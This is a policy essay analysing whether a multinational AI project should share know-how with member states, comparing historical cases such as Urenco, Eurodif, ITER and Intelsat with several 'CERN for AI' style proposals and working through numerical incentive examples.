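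Urenco's members responded by becoming stricter with outsiders rather than by withholding centrifuge know-how from one another. When Urenco built a plant in the United States, and when France decided to replace its ageing enrichment plant with centrifuges, the operators received the machines as "black boxes", which they can run without learning how to make them. France also bought half of the company that manufactures the centrifuges, but on terms that kept the technology away from its plant operator. Both countries had enriched uranium by other methods for decades and could have afforded to develop a centrifuge, but they accepted black boxes because they needed working plants more than they needed the know-how.

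### Iran's share in Eurodif

France had meanwhile organised a different partnership, Eurodif, founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. It built an enrichment plant in the Rhône valley that used a French method, gaseous diffusion. The foreign partners put up money and received a share of the enriched uranium, but France kept the technology to itself.

Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent through a joint company with the French. The Shah's government also lent a billion dollars towards the plant. In return Iran had a claim on a tenth of the output, which suited its plans to build many reactors.

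After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and demanded its loan back. When it later wanted the uranium, France would not deliver it. The two countries argued for more than a decade before they settled in 1991. Iran got its money back with interest and remained an indirect shareholder, but never received any enriched uranium.

By then Iran was working on its own supply. It began its centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s and bought designs from Khan's network in 1987. The designs used technology stolen from Urenco, which had meant to keep it among its three members. Iran was a shareholder in Eurodif, and Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel.

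They have an obvious interest in saying so, because the argument makes the centrifuges look like a purely commercial precaution. Iran was also at war with Iraq when the programme began, and international inspectors later found evidence that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Know-how from Eurodif would have been of limited use, since a diffusion plant is enormous and needs a lot of electricity. The affair does show how weak a claim on a product can be compared with an engineer's training, which the French could not have taken back. They could stop deliveries because they controlled the plant.

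But Belgium, Italy and Spain had the same bargain as Iran, and it worked for them. They received no technology either, but they trusted France to deliver and it did. They stayed in Eurodif for decades and never built enrichment plants of their own. For a state that only wants fuel, a reliable supplier may be nearly as good as having the technology, and much cheaper.

### What so few cases can show

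The cases suggest that sharing know-how gives states a reason to join a project and stay in it, and that withholding it gives them a reason to look elsewhere. They also suggest that know-how isn't always decisive, since Britain turned down ITER's licence when few contracts were left to go with it, and Eurodif's European partners were content without receiving any know-how.

The strongest objection is that the excluded states would have built their own systems anyway. China almost certainly would have, since its first navigation satellites were in orbit before it joined Galileo, and Britain probably would have built its own bomb. The record is consistent with this reading, in which access to knowledge affects how quickly a capable state gets its own system, what it duplicates and how much it cooperates along the way, but doesn't cause its wish for independence.

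Distrust also biases the comparison against secrecy. The EU kept its protected signal from China because it saw China as a possible opponent, and China had good reason to want its own system because it saw Europe the same way. This distrust would have led to both the secrecy and the rival system, whether or not one caused the other. Urenco's three members, by contrast, were allies before they shared anything, so some of the loyalty that looks like a result of sharing may have made the sharing possible.

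Only the events of 1943 partly avoid this problem, because the same two allies worked under both rules, sharing and withholding, within a year. The result was in the expected direction, but it comes from one country that was fighting for its survival and had no realistic alternative. A state in peacetime might have left the project in January, or might not have cared that know-how was being withheld.

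So the cases are evidence of which way the incentive pushes, but not of how strongly. They are not enough to estimate how much more a government would pay for full access, or what share of states would stay out without it. They are also limited to cases that left treaties, quarrels and official histories. A state that decided a project offered too little and never applied would have left hardly any record, and those decisions would reveal the most about what a project loses through secrecy.

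## What a joint AI project has to share, and what proposals would share

How much a joint AI project would lose through secrecy depends on what it could share. In most of the historical cases, a state wanted one thing, such as a bomb design or a protected satellite signal. An AI project would produce several valuable things, and could give its members some of them and withhold others.

### What the project would produce

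| Output | Who could use it | How easily others could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Published science | Anyone with the training to understand it | Freely |
| Safety methods and test results | Other AI developers, regulators, security agencies | Easily, since most of it is documents and code |
| Engineering know-how | Organisations that run very large computing clusters | Slowly, mostly by hiring people |
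| Training recipe | States and firms that can afford a large training run | The documents easily, the skill slowly |
| Weights | Anyone with enough suitable chips | Perfectly, like any other file |
| Use of the finished model | Anyone to whom the project gives access | In part, by training another model on its answers |
| Trained staff | Whoever employs them | Not at all, but rivals can hire them |
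| Revenue | Whoever the members agree to pay | Not at all |

It is best to publish some safety work and keep some secret. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a European think tank, proposes sharing most research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, but putting the unit that assesses dangerous capabilities behind much stronger security. Every developer could use a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but publishing the questions that got a model to help would also be useful to terrorists.

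A model's weights and its training recipe are worth different things to a state. The weights give it today's model, while the recipe lets it build the next one, change what goes into the training, and check how the project made the original. Companies have released the weights of many models for anyone to download, but they typically keep the training data and methods secret, as Anthony Annunziata of IBM pointed out in the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*. The companies also seem to know different parts of the recipe. Brundage observes that when one company publishes new capabilities, they fairly often surprise the others, which suggests that pooling their methods would produce better models than any of them has alone.

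A state that can only use the finished model depends on whoever runs it, much as Iran depended on France for enriched uranium. Users can copy some of the model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers (distillation). The copy is usually weaker, and the project can make copying harder by limiting each user's queries.

Members might also hope to get trained engineers back from the project, but these engineers would have plenty of other offers. Juijn and colleagues report that only 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and that more than 13 per cent leave for the United States. A small country could send its best people to the project and lose them to an American company.

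Revenue is the easiest of the eight to divide, because the project can split it in any proportion and paying a member reveals no secrets.

### Where the comparison with fusion fails

ITER can license its inventions to seven members partly because nobody can do much with them quickly. A country that stole every drawing of the machine would still need wire factories, experienced welders and a nuclear licence. ITER's own builders have the drawings and still don't expect to begin research until 2034. Other countries would also have years to notice the construction.

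Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. A few servers may be enough to run one copy of a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train, and the thief doesn't need to understand how the model works. The owner still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and it can't get the copy back.

Sharing weights with more members therefore adds risk in a way that sharing a reactor design does not. Suppose each of seven members kept a copy and had a 5 per cent chance each year of having it stolen. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 30 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent for a single copy with the same protection. The real numbers are unknown, but the safety of the shared secret would depend largely on the least careful member.

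The fusion comparison works better for the training recipe, because using the recipe takes a lot of hardware. According to Juijn and colleagues, the EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total in 2024, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Even with a complete recipe, most states could not have trained a leading model on their own computers. They would also have trouble making the chips, since the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one of the machines required, as Brundage points out.

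But this barrier is lower than the one facing a fusion programme, and it gets lower over time. A state with money can rent chips, or build a data centre in a year or two if it can get the electricity. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance. Juijn and colleagues cite a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, which seemed about as good as the original GPT-4 of March 2023 but cost between a hundredth and a two-hundredth as much to use. They caution that prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency. The cost of a tokamak is not falling in a similar way. A recipe that only a superpower can use today may be within reach of a medium-sized country in a few years, although better models will probably exist by then.

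The comparison also fails for construction, because ITER's members learn by making parts of the machine at home, and a training run is hard to divide this way. The chips have to exchange data constantly at high speed, and Juijn and colleagues argue that spreading them across many countries would waste too much of their capacity. They want between one and five computing sites and a single centre for the researchers. Most members would have no part of the machine to build and would have to learn by sending people to the centre.

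An AI project could let every member use the finished model over the internet on the day it was ready, without showing any of them how it worked. This is one advantage over ITER, whose members get only knowledge, contracts and experiments.

### Five proposals

Each of the following proposals would have several countries develop AI together. They differ greatly in size and in how much they would share.

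The European proposal is the most detailed. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, followed the 2024 report in early 2025. The laboratory would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, including about 25 billion for data centres. Its founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area states, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

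Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, had already called for a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she announced 20 billion euros for "gigafactories" and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. These are large computing centres for companies and researchers to share, so they would provide the hardware in the blueprint but not the jointly run laboratory, which nobody has built.

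Brundage's project would start with a small group of companies and countries, preferably led by the United States, and he hopes every country would eventually join. It would first make chips and data centres secure, then work on safety. It would combine the members' computing power and methods to build much more capable AI only after those two steps, and would finally distribute the benefits around the world. He admits that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", and it has not been worked out in detail.

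The Multilateral AI Research Institute, or MAIRI, would be much smaller. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 Stanford University paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, developed the idea from a recommendation by an American national security commission. A university in the United States would host the institute, and the American government and like-minded allies would pay for it. One of its models was a programme of national AI institutes that receive up to 4 million dollars a year each. The paper describes research on CERN's scale as beyond the scope of its proposal. More than four years later, MAIRI does not appear to have opened.

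In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the most closed design, a Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They left open how to persuade governments to agree to this. The consortium depends on such a moratorium, and no government has adopted one.

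Project Tapestry is the newest of the five and the only one that has trained anything. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April to develop an open model that participants would train together without handing over their data, and could then build on. The first results came in September, from two tests across four sites in India, Australia and the United States. BharatGen, a government-backed Indian group, ran one of the tests with Monash University in Australia, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026).

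So far these are proofs of concept, and the AI Alliance naturally presents them favourably in its press releases. The project is a consortium of institutions rather than a treaty organisation, although governments have shown interest. Vietnam has said it intends to collaborate with Tapestry on a national model.

### Who would get the research

Except for MAGIC, all of these projects would release a good deal of their research.

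The European laboratory would sort its programmes into two tiers. The lower tier would contain most of the research, which universities and companies could help carry out. Because this work needs little protection, the laboratory could spread it across many countries. Research with possible military or criminal uses would go into the upper tier, and in-house teams would do almost all of it. The blueprint also reserves at least a quarter of the laboratory's staff and computing budget for basic research on trustworthy AI, so that commercial work does not crowd it out.

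Under the 2024 proposal, any member government would have to meet strict cybersecurity requirements before it could see the upper tier of research, and a country from outside the EU might also have to meet conditions on the rule of law. A small state could therefore pay its contribution and still have to improve its security before it received the most valuable results. This is looser than a need-to-know rule, because a government that qualified would not have to show that it needed the information for a particular task.

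Brundage is more willing to divide secrets within the project, but he would let independent scientists study the most capable models on site or through specially designed remote access, without receiving the weights. He would also publish some scientific breakthroughs and sell some applications early on, so that participants benefit before the project is finished.

Zhang and colleagues list open data among MAIRI's guiding principles. They leave the rules on intellectual property, including who would own an invention and who could use it, to a founding agreement that the members would negotiate. At ITER the equivalent rules fill an annex to the treaty, though a small research institute might manage with a looser agreement.

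Tapestry would publish the most. On its *Frontier · Sovereign AI* page, the AI Alliance promises to make every finding from the September tests public, including disappointing ones. Participants keep their training data private, and each can build its own version of the shared model and control how it is used.

### Who would get the models

The European blueprint has three stages for releasing models. At first, the laboratory would publish its models for anyone to use and modify. Once a model became too dangerous for that, the laboratory would license the weights to approved firms, which would help fund its programmes in return. For models that posed extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and sell only access to the models.

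Membership also determines access to the protected models. Full members would have votes and "access to upper-tier security models", while partial members would get only less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud. But "access" could mean a copy of the weights, permission to inspect them, or just an account. The difference matters a great deal to a state that wants to be independent. It could keep running its own copy even if it fell out with the project, whereas an account would give it only a claim on a product, the kind of arrangement that failed Iran.

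The laboratory could also turn away a company from a full member country if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could sometimes join particular programmes under strict security rules, and private companies that financed a programme could receive part of the rights to its results. A member state might therefore have a weaker claim to an invention than a company that had paid for the work.

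How safely the project could share weights also depends on its security. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels. The first stops amateurs, and the fifth might stop a leading state's spies even when the theft is one of their top priorities. Juijn and colleagues propose levels one and two for the lower tier and three and four for the upper, so even the upper tier might not withstand a determined attack by a major power. They acknowledge that level five may become necessary. Brundage wants level five before the members start combining their work on capabilities.

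Once that protection was in place, Brundage would have the project share its benefits with the whole world. Some users would get limited access to the strongest model over the internet, while weaker versions would be more freely available. The project could also place weaker models in sealed data centres abroad, like Urenco's black-box centrifuges. It might release some weights openly, although nobody could undo that. Brundage doesn't say which of these benefits the project would reserve for members.

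MAGIC would distribute the benefits equitably among the signatories, but would not share its models or the knowledge behind them. The benefits could be medicines, money or supervised use of a model, and a state deciding whether to join would want to know which.

In Tapestry, each member site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed weights to the others. The sites combine the results and repeat the process, so the model learns from all the data without any of it leaving its country. This keeps the data private, though not perfectly, because a model can memorise parts of its training data.

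This method could also let members learn by doing the work, which would be difficult with a single European training centre. Whether it can produce a leading model is disputed. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page claims that distributed training has already matched ordinary methods, whereas Juijn and colleagues considered the loss of efficiency too great in 2024. The methods have improved since then, but a test with four sites is too small to settle the question.

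### What states are supposed to gain

| Proposal | Rule for sharing | Stated reason for a state to join |
|---|---|---|
| European "CERN for AI" | Most research open; sensitive research and advanced models for full members, with security conditions | A share of the benefits, and less dependence on foreign companies |
| Global "CERN for AI" | Methods partly divided among staff; use of the models, or weaker versions, spread worldwide | Access to advanced AI, protection from rivals' AI, and influence over the project |
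| MAIRI | Open data in principle; inventions under terms still to be negotiated | Research facilities, joint projects, fellowships and training |
| MAGIC | Models and know-how kept inside; benefits divided among signatories | Protection from dangerous AI, and an equitable share of the benefits |
| Project Tapestry | Shared model and findings open to all; participants keep their data and their own versions | A more capable model than most could build alone, with control over data and use |

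Know-how is seldom the main attraction in these proposals. Juijn and colleagues name benefit-sharing as the chief incentive for new members. They suggest giving countries shares in the laboratory's income from licences and paid access to the models, under rules that favour small members but still encourage large ones to invest more. At ITER, by contrast, each member gets the same licence whatever it pays, and there is no income to divide.

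They also appeal to the fear of losing access to AI. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back some AI products from the European market, and the report warns that Europe could one day lose access to American models altogether. A government that fears this could greatly value a guaranteed right to use the laboratory's models, even without the training recipe.

The blueprint says that scientists and engineers would bring techniques back to their home institutions, and that involving countries during development would make them more likely to adopt the results. But the most valuable techniques would come from the upper tier, where outside collaboration would be very limited. How much a returning engineer could pass on would depend on her government's clearance.

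MAIRI relies more on skills than the other closed or tiered proposals. Its members' researchers would work in its laboratory, which would also train students and visiting fellows. Zhang and colleagues support the case for collaboration with a study of ten countries and regions, which found that papers with authors from at least four countries were the most likely to be highly cited. This does not show that collaboration improved the research, because large teams also tend to form around important questions and have more colleagues to cite them.

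Skills matter to Tapestry's participants too. Vietnam's consul general in San Francisco, Hoang Anh Tuan, said the project would help build "the engineers and institutions" that his country needs to operate and improve AI. Outsiders will be able to download the shared model, but they would not get the experience of training it. Major contributors would also have representatives on the project's board.

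### CERN's name without its duty to publish

Of the proposals, only the European laboratory and Brundage's project are called a "CERN for AI", and neither would have to publish its results as CERN does. Brundage takes from CERN the idea that countries can pool resources for civilian science and run expensive facilities together. He wants the project to be open about who can change a model's behaviour and what goes wrong, but that is different from publishing how to build the model.

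The Centre for Future Generations proposes more openness. The laboratory would release most of its research and would need a clear security reason to keep anything secret. But the members' representatives would approve the security framework, and no treaty clause would oblige them to keep publishing, so they could restrict more of the work as the models improved.

The blueprint also compares its full and partial members to CERN's members, associates and observers. The comparison only partly holds, because CERN's associates can read the same results as its full members, while in the proposed laboratory what a state was allowed to know would depend on its tier. Among the five proposals, Tapestry comes closest to CERN's practice of publishing for both members and outsiders, although it doesn't use the CERN name.

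## What members lose under need-to-know, and what could replace it

A joint AI project could offer its members money, votes and use of the finished model while keeping its most valuable know-how from them. The argument that this would drive members away has four steps:

1. States join a project partly to get know-how that they would not get by staying out.
2. A need-to-know rule withholds most of that know-how.
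3. The other benefits of membership do not fully make up for the loss.
4. So fewer states join, or those that join pay less.

Each of the first three steps fails for some states, and a simple calculation helps show which states would mind the secrecy and how much.

### A worked example

Suppose a medium-sized state with good engineers is deciding whether to join. The table lists invented values for what each benefit is worth to the state. Staying out is worth 3, because the state could spend its contribution on its own programme and buy AI services from companies.

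| | Member-only sharing | Need-to-know |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | 6 | 1 |
| Contracts and trained staff | 3 | 2 |
| Use of the model | 4 | 4 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 |
| Cost | −10 | −10 |
| Net value of joining | 5 | −1 |
| Value of staying out | 3 | 3 |

The state joins under member-only sharing. Under need-to-know, its firms and engineers also learn less because each sees only one part of the work, and joining is then worth 4 less to the state than staying out.

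The state might still join at a lower price. It would pay up to 12 under member-only sharing but at most 6 under need-to-know. If seven such states each paid 6 instead of 10, the project's budget would fall from 70 to 42. The project could then afford less computing power, so the model would be worse for all seven.

Open publication, by contrast, makes staying out more attractive. Let *a* be the share of the know-how that an outsider can use once the project has published it. This is less than 1 if the outsider gets the documents late and lacks the skill that members gained from the work. Staying out is worth 3 + 6*a*, while joining is still worth 5, so joining is at least as good only if *a* is at most one third. A state that could use half of the published know-how would get 6 by staying out.

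These calculations assume that the project will go ahead whether or not the state joins, which a large contributor may doubt. If *p* is the chance that the project survives without the state, staying out under open publication is worth 3 + 6*ap*, and the state should join if *ap* is at most one third. Even a state that could use everything the project published (*a* = 1) should join if it thinks the project has at most a one-in-three chance of surviving without it.

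Under need-to-know, being indispensable gives a state less reason to join, since an outsider gets no know-how from the project anyway. It matters only if the state would suffer from the project's failure, for example by becoming dependent on a rival's AI. If the state values that outcome at −2, it will accept the −1 from joining when *p* is at most one fifth. Few states could believe they matter that much. The Netherlands might, as the home of ASML, but a state in that position could also refuse to join until the others offered it more know-how.

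### Do states join for know-how?

Capable states have gone to some trouble to get know-how, as Britain did in 1943, but they usually wanted other things as well. So did the members of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat's structure for AI, lists what members got for their capital: satellite service, a return on their investment, contracts if their firms were competitive, and free access to all inventions and technical data.

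According to the paper, the European members gained mainly the technology and a say in running the system. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough, so they might have joined for the service alone. The United States could have built the satellites by itself, but it wanted partners because it hoped for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. Intelsat supports the claim that states value know-how, but it doesn't show that any of them would have stayed out if they had not been offered it.

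States with few chips and few AI engineers have less use for know-how. If all the know-how were worth only 2 to such a state, the state would lose 2 in total under need-to-know (1 in know-how and 1 in contracts and staff) instead of 6. With a fee of 6, it would net 5 under member-only sharing and 3 under need-to-know, which is no worse than staying out. Secrecy would therefore mainly deter the states that have the most to contribute and are most able to build a rival.

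### How much would need-to-know withhold?

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a very strict version of need-to-know in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar AI projects. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from member countries.

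The ban on similar work would hurt members most. A state gains skills from a joint project when its engineers come home, but the ban would stop them from using those skills there. In the example, contracts and trained staff might then be worth 1 instead of 2.

Member governments can still learn a good deal from budgets, board papers and conversations with their own nationals, and knowing that a method works can save months of trying others. A model good enough to help with AI research might also help its users work out parts of its own training recipe, unless the project blocked such requests.

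Hausenloy and colleagues claim that economic benefits and greater global safety would still give states strong reasons to join without seeing the internal research. Of the two, only the economic benefits give states a reason to join, because they would go only to signatories, while greater safety would also reach states that stayed out.

Their claim is more plausible if the consortium's moratorium on outside development works. Members would also stop selling advanced chips to non-members. A state that could neither build advanced AI nor buy it might value staying out at less than −1, and would then join even on poor terms. But it would be joining to escape the restrictions on outsiders, and might leave once it could get chips elsewhere.

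### The security case for need-to-know

The best reason for need-to-know is that sharing know-how could spread dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed an American-led partnership of allies and companies with very strict information security. The paper warned that AI companies could not yet reliably stop criminal groups or insiders from stealing their secrets, let alone a capable state's spies.

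Even safety research can be dangerous if it leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the consortium finds a way to get the same abilities from smaller models, which would be easier to understand and control. If the method leaked, other developers could use it to make the largest models much more capable.

The worked example leaves out this danger. Suppose sharing with all members raises the chance of a disastrous leak by 10 percentage points, and a leak would make every state in the world lose 20. Each state then loses 2 on average, whether it joined or not. Joining is now worth 3 and staying out 1, so the state still joins by the same margin as before. The number of states that join is therefore weak evidence of whether the sharing is safe. Each state weighs only its own gains and losses, while most of the harm from a leak would fall on people in other countries.

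Secrecy can also increase the danger. A capable state that stays out because it would learn too little may start its own project, perhaps with less caution and with its own weights that could be stolen. Need-to-know reduces the risk from each member but may increase the number of projects, and nobody has measured either effect. The increase in projects is probably small when few states could build a leading model and larger when many could, so the case for secrecy weakens as training gets cheaper.

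Secrecy may also lower the quality of the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that secrecy can prevent facts and policies from being properly debated or checked, and that security clearance can involve intrusive questions and limits on travel. Some good researchers would refuse to accept these conditions. The project would also need engineers who can see how all the parts fit together, and they would know enough to give away most of its secrets.

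Secrecy might make membership more valuable by making use of the model more exclusive. A state that shares an advanced model with six others has an advantage over everyone else, which a leak would end. Member-only sharing already keeps the know-how from outsiders, so need-to-know adds only any extra protection it gives against leaks. In the example, the state would break even only if use of the model were worth 8 instead of 4. That seems a large increase to expect from better protection alone, though a state that mainly wanted a military advantage might disagree.

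Finally, the United States would bring most of the know-how to the project, so it would give away more than it received and might refuse to join on the terms other capable states would want. The partnership proposal compares its plan to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme behind the F-35, in which allies get limited access and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first. Eight other countries helped pay to develop the plane, so limited access can be enough to attract partners. But in 2006 Britain, the largest foreign contributor, threatened not to buy the plane without the technology to operate it independently.

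### Rewards for joining and rewards for staying

One weakness of know-how as a reward is that a member can leave and use it to compete. ITER's licences, for example, remain valid after a member withdraws.

The worked example can be split into two equal halves. In each half, the state pays 5 and gets half of its contracts, use and influence, and being outside is worth 1.5. Joining looks equally attractive at the start whether know-how arrives evenly or mostly in the first half, but the timing affects whether the state stays. If know-how arrives evenly, the second half is worth 2.5 to a member, so the state stays. If 5 of the 6 units arrive in the first half, the second half is worth only 0.5, so the state does better to leave. It may do better still by using what it learned to start a rival project.

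Need-to-know would limit what a departing member could take, but it would also give members less reason to stay. ITER instead makes leaving expensive. A departing member still owes its contribution to construction and, if it leaves during operation, its share of the cost of dismantling the machine. In the example, a state that still had to pay the second 5 would get −3.5 by leaving, so it would stay, provided the other members could collect the money.

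A good magnet design stays useful for decades, whereas an AI training recipe may be out of date within a year or two. A member that leaves an AI project would probably lose its lead quickly unless it can keep improving the recipe by itself. A project could therefore encourage members to join by giving them a permanent licence to what they receive, and encourage them to stay by sending updates only to current members.

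Promises of more influence later can have a similar effect. Under Intelsat's first agreements, the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. In return, it promised to renegotiate, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent. The promise gave its allies a reason to stay while they were weak. By the 1980s, Intelsat was competing with regional satellite systems, including a European one. The technical data Intelsat had shared may have helped its members build these systems, but by then it had run a global service for more than a decade.

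### Access that a government can cut off

Events in 2026 showed that a government can take away access to a finished model, which seems the natural replacement for the know-how members would lose. In April the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. It proposed to add about 70 more, but the White House objected, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use.

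On 12 June the American government went further and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not do this reliably and cut off all users, according to TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at about the same time, but the government checked each customer.

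The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June, but the Commerce Department can reimpose them, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Europe's governments evidently want to use such models even if they never learn how to make them. But nobody was offering them the training recipe, so their efforts are weak evidence of how much they would value it.

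A promise of use is therefore worth less if one government can cancel it overnight. If the state in the example thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing access, use of the model would be worth 3 instead of 4, and joining under need-to-know would have a net value of −2.

But the same restrictions make staying out less attractive, because an outsider can no longer count on buying the best models from companies. If a joint project guaranteed members the use of its models more firmly than an American company could, it might attract them even if it kept its know-how secret. They might have few alternatives. *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column in Business Standard, cites reports that China is considering limits on exports of its own best models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, an AI company that would profit if governments built alternatives to American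 technology, told Axios that they had decided to work with that technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

The June order also showed how hard it is to withhold information by nationality. The column points out that many people working on Anthropic's models are not American citizens. A joint project with staff from every member country would have the same difficulty keeping some members' governments from learning what their own nationals were working on.

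### Seven possible substitutes

To replace know-how, a benefit should go to members and not to outsiders, and it should be hard to take away.

| Benefit | Do outsiders get it too? | What a member keeps if the project cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how, for comparison | No | What it has learned so far |
| Guaranteed use of the model | Sometimes, if they pay | Nothing, unless it holds a working copy |
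| Revenue | Not necessarily | Past payments |
| Computing power | No | Any chips on its own territory |
| Votes | No | Nothing |
| Inspection rights | No | What its inspectors remember |
| Staff placements | Rarely | The engineers' skill |
| Published safety research | Yes | All of it |

*Guaranteed use.* *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a "CERN for AI" could give customers in all participating countries online access to its models. After the events of June, members would probably want a firmer guarantee than an online account. The project could promise each member a fixed share of its computing capacity, so that one large user couldn't crowd out the others, and require a vote before anyone lost access. It could also run a sealed copy of the model in each member's territory, though every copy would be another target for thieves.

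*Revenue.* *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists sharing the proceeds of AI as one option, along with sharing access to AI and the resources to build it. It warns that powerful states could use any of these benefits to pressure weaker ones. A share of the profits may satisfy a state that joined as an investment, but it does little for one that wants independence, because that state could not use the money to buy the training recipe if nobody was willing to sell it.

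*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. Computing power is one such resource, and it has the advantage that a member can keep any chips located on its own territory after a quarrel. The member could use them to run models that companies have released openly, but it could not run the project's model without a copy of the weights.

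Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. The eight other founding members would share 15 per cent, less than 2 per cent each on average. Major decisions, including the release of weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. This power protects members from bad decisions but doesn't give them anything to use.

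The plan also has an unusual way of giving members control without sharing knowledge with them. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding member could also shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. This might reassure a small member that the United States could not simply take over the project. But a shutdown would also deprive that member of the model, so the power to order one is useful mainly as a threat.

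*Inspection rights.* Members that vote on a model without knowing how the project trained it have to trust the people who know. Inspectors could check for hidden instructions or unsafe shortcuts without taking documents home. In a modest precedent, ITER's Council appoints an independent assessor every two years, who has access to all the staff, accounts and records needed to judge the management but must follow ITER's confidentiality rules. An AI project would need technical experts whom each member trusted, and small states might have trouble finding them.

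*Staff placements* come closest to replacing the know-how members lose, because engineers take their skills home. That also makes placements hard to combine with need-to-know. A project could place visiting engineers in less sensitive work and let them use what they learned after they leave, which would preserve some of the value that MAGIC's ban on similar work would destroy.

*Published safety research* could do more good than anything else on the list, but it gives states no reason to join unless members receive it earlier than non-members or help choose the research questions.

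In the worked example, the substitutes would have to add 4 to close the gap. Revenue, staff placements, inspection rights and firmer guarantees of use might each add 1, which would be just enough. So other benefits can replace know-how if a state values them highly enough, but the project would need to offer several at once and pay for most of them. Even then, a member could not carry on alone if the project collapsed.

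Some benefits could also go to outsiders. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10 per cent of shares in the project for countries that agree not to train frontier models, whether or not they join, and would give those countries cheap but restricted use of the project's models. This would make membership less attractive, but it would give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or start a competing project.

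### A layered rule

ITER's exception for trade secrets offers a model for a rule between sharing all know-how and sharing almost none. A supplier keeps its secret, the ITER Organization may use it to run the machine, and the other members get an offer to buy the part or a licence. An AI project could similarly withhold its most dangerous know-how but give members what that know-how helps to make.

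| Layer | What it contains | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Safety research and test methods that would not help an attacker | Everyone |
| Shared | Engineering know-how, test results, accident reports and most of the training recipe | Every member government that meets a common security standard |
| Closed | Weights, dangerous test data and the most dangerous parts of the recipe | Project staff who need it; members get use of the model and inspection rights |

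The shared layer would be the default. The project's staff would have to give a written reason to move an item into the closed layer, and the item would return to the shared layer after a year unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep it closed. Each member could send a cleared inspector to check that the item belonged there. Without such limits, the closed layer would probably keep growing, because officials risk more by releasing a dangerous document than by withholding a harmless one.

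ITER requires only best efforts to arrange that offer. The AI project should be strictly required to let each member use the model, with a fixed share of computing capacity and terms no worse than anyone else's. Some of ITER's rules would work as they are. Confidential information must be clearly marked, and the recipient may use it only for stated purposes. ITER's members must also keep records, visible to the other members, of the licences they grant. Similar records of who received which documents would help the AI project trace a leak.

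The rule should also say what happens when a member leaves or breaks its promises. A departing member could keep the shared documents it already had, but after a notice period it would lose updates, votes and use of the model. It would still owe its agreed contribution. For misconduct, the Centre for Future Generations suggests penalties ranging from suspending a member's votes to restricting its access to sensitive technology and, for serious breaches such as passing on technology without permission, expelling it.

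In the worked example, suppose the layered rule gave the state know-how worth 4 and left the other benefits as they were under member-only sharing. Joining would then net the state 3, the same as staying out, so a slightly better guarantee of use would be enough to persuade it to join.

Several groups would still object:

- A state that wants to build a leading model without anyone's help would miss the closed parts of the recipe. China would probably have left Galileo under a rule like this too.
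- The United States might consider the shared layer too generous. It could argue that any method that makes a model much more useful also makes it more dangerous. If that is largely true, the shared layer would be nearly empty and members would be back under need-to-know.
- Small members might not be able to afford the security standard. The project could let their officials read shared documents at a secure site, but they would learn less than larger members unless they also had engineers there.
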